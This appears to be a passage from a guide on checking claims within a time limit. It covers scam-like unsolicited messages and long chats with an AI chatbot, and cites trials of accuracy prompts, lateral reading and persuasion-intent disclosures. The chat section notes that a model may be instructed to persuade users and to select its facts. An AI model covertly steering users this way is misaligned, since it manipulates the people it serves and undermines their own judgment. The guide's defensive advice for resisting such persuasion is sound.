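The case for choosing by consequence and for the time limit rests on reasoning. Trials support the accuracy question. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* found across 20 US experiments that such prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines. However, in the eight experiments that measured attention, the prompts had no detectable effect on the third of participants who failed most of the attention checks. Trials of lateral reading support looking up the source, though they mainly tested students who had hours of lessons.

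### An unsolicited message asking for action

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| See what the message asks for. If it wants money, a password or a click, contact the supposed sender through details you find elsewhere | Under 1 minute | Reasoning |
| Ask what this sender would leave out | 1 minute | Reasoning, since the recent trials of intent warnings used chats |
| Look up the sender | 3 minutes | Trials of lateral reading on websites |
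| Search in neutral words for the full set of cases behind the main claim | 5 minutes | Mostly reasoning, since trials of searching had mixed results |

A reader can stop checking as soon as nothing they could still find would change their decision. If the resident learns that the would-be buyer wrote the water message, she still needs the list of towns, because the buyer's figures may be right. If she finds the list and sees that bills rose in nine of the 13 towns, she can stop without checking the leak rate. If the ten minutes run out, she should leave the claim about bills out of her decision.

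Running out of time to finish the checks is a reason to delay an irreversible step, such as a large payment. If the sender won't allow a delay, she has another reason not to pay.

### A long chat with a model

Nobody can look up 37 claims during a conversation, so most of the work comes before and after it.

1. Before starting, write down your opinion and remind yourself that the model may have instructions to persuade you and may select its facts.
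2. Afterwards, write down your opinion again. If you would still make the same decision, stop there.
3. If you wouldn't, pick the one or two claims that changed your mind and look them up outside the chat.
4. Put off the decision until you have done so. If you can't find independent support for those claims, go back to your earlier opinion for now.

The reminder has the best support. Orchinik and Rand's experiments support it, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent and practices reduced persuasion by 6.83 points compared with disclosing only that it was an AI. The reduction wasn't just due to people leaving the conversation early. There was also no sign that it depended on how much they had supported the policy beforehand, which counts against the idea that warnings mainly help people defend opinions they already hold.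 In these trials, though, someone else gave the warning, and a reminder that people give themselves may be weaker.

The case for writing down an opinion rests on reasoning, and doing so won't prevent persuasion. Participants in the conspiracy experiments wrote theirs down before the chat, and many still changed their minds. A written record only makes the change easier to notice. The evidence for looking up the decisive claims is carried over from trials on websites. No one appears to have tested whether waiting a day or a week before deciding helps.
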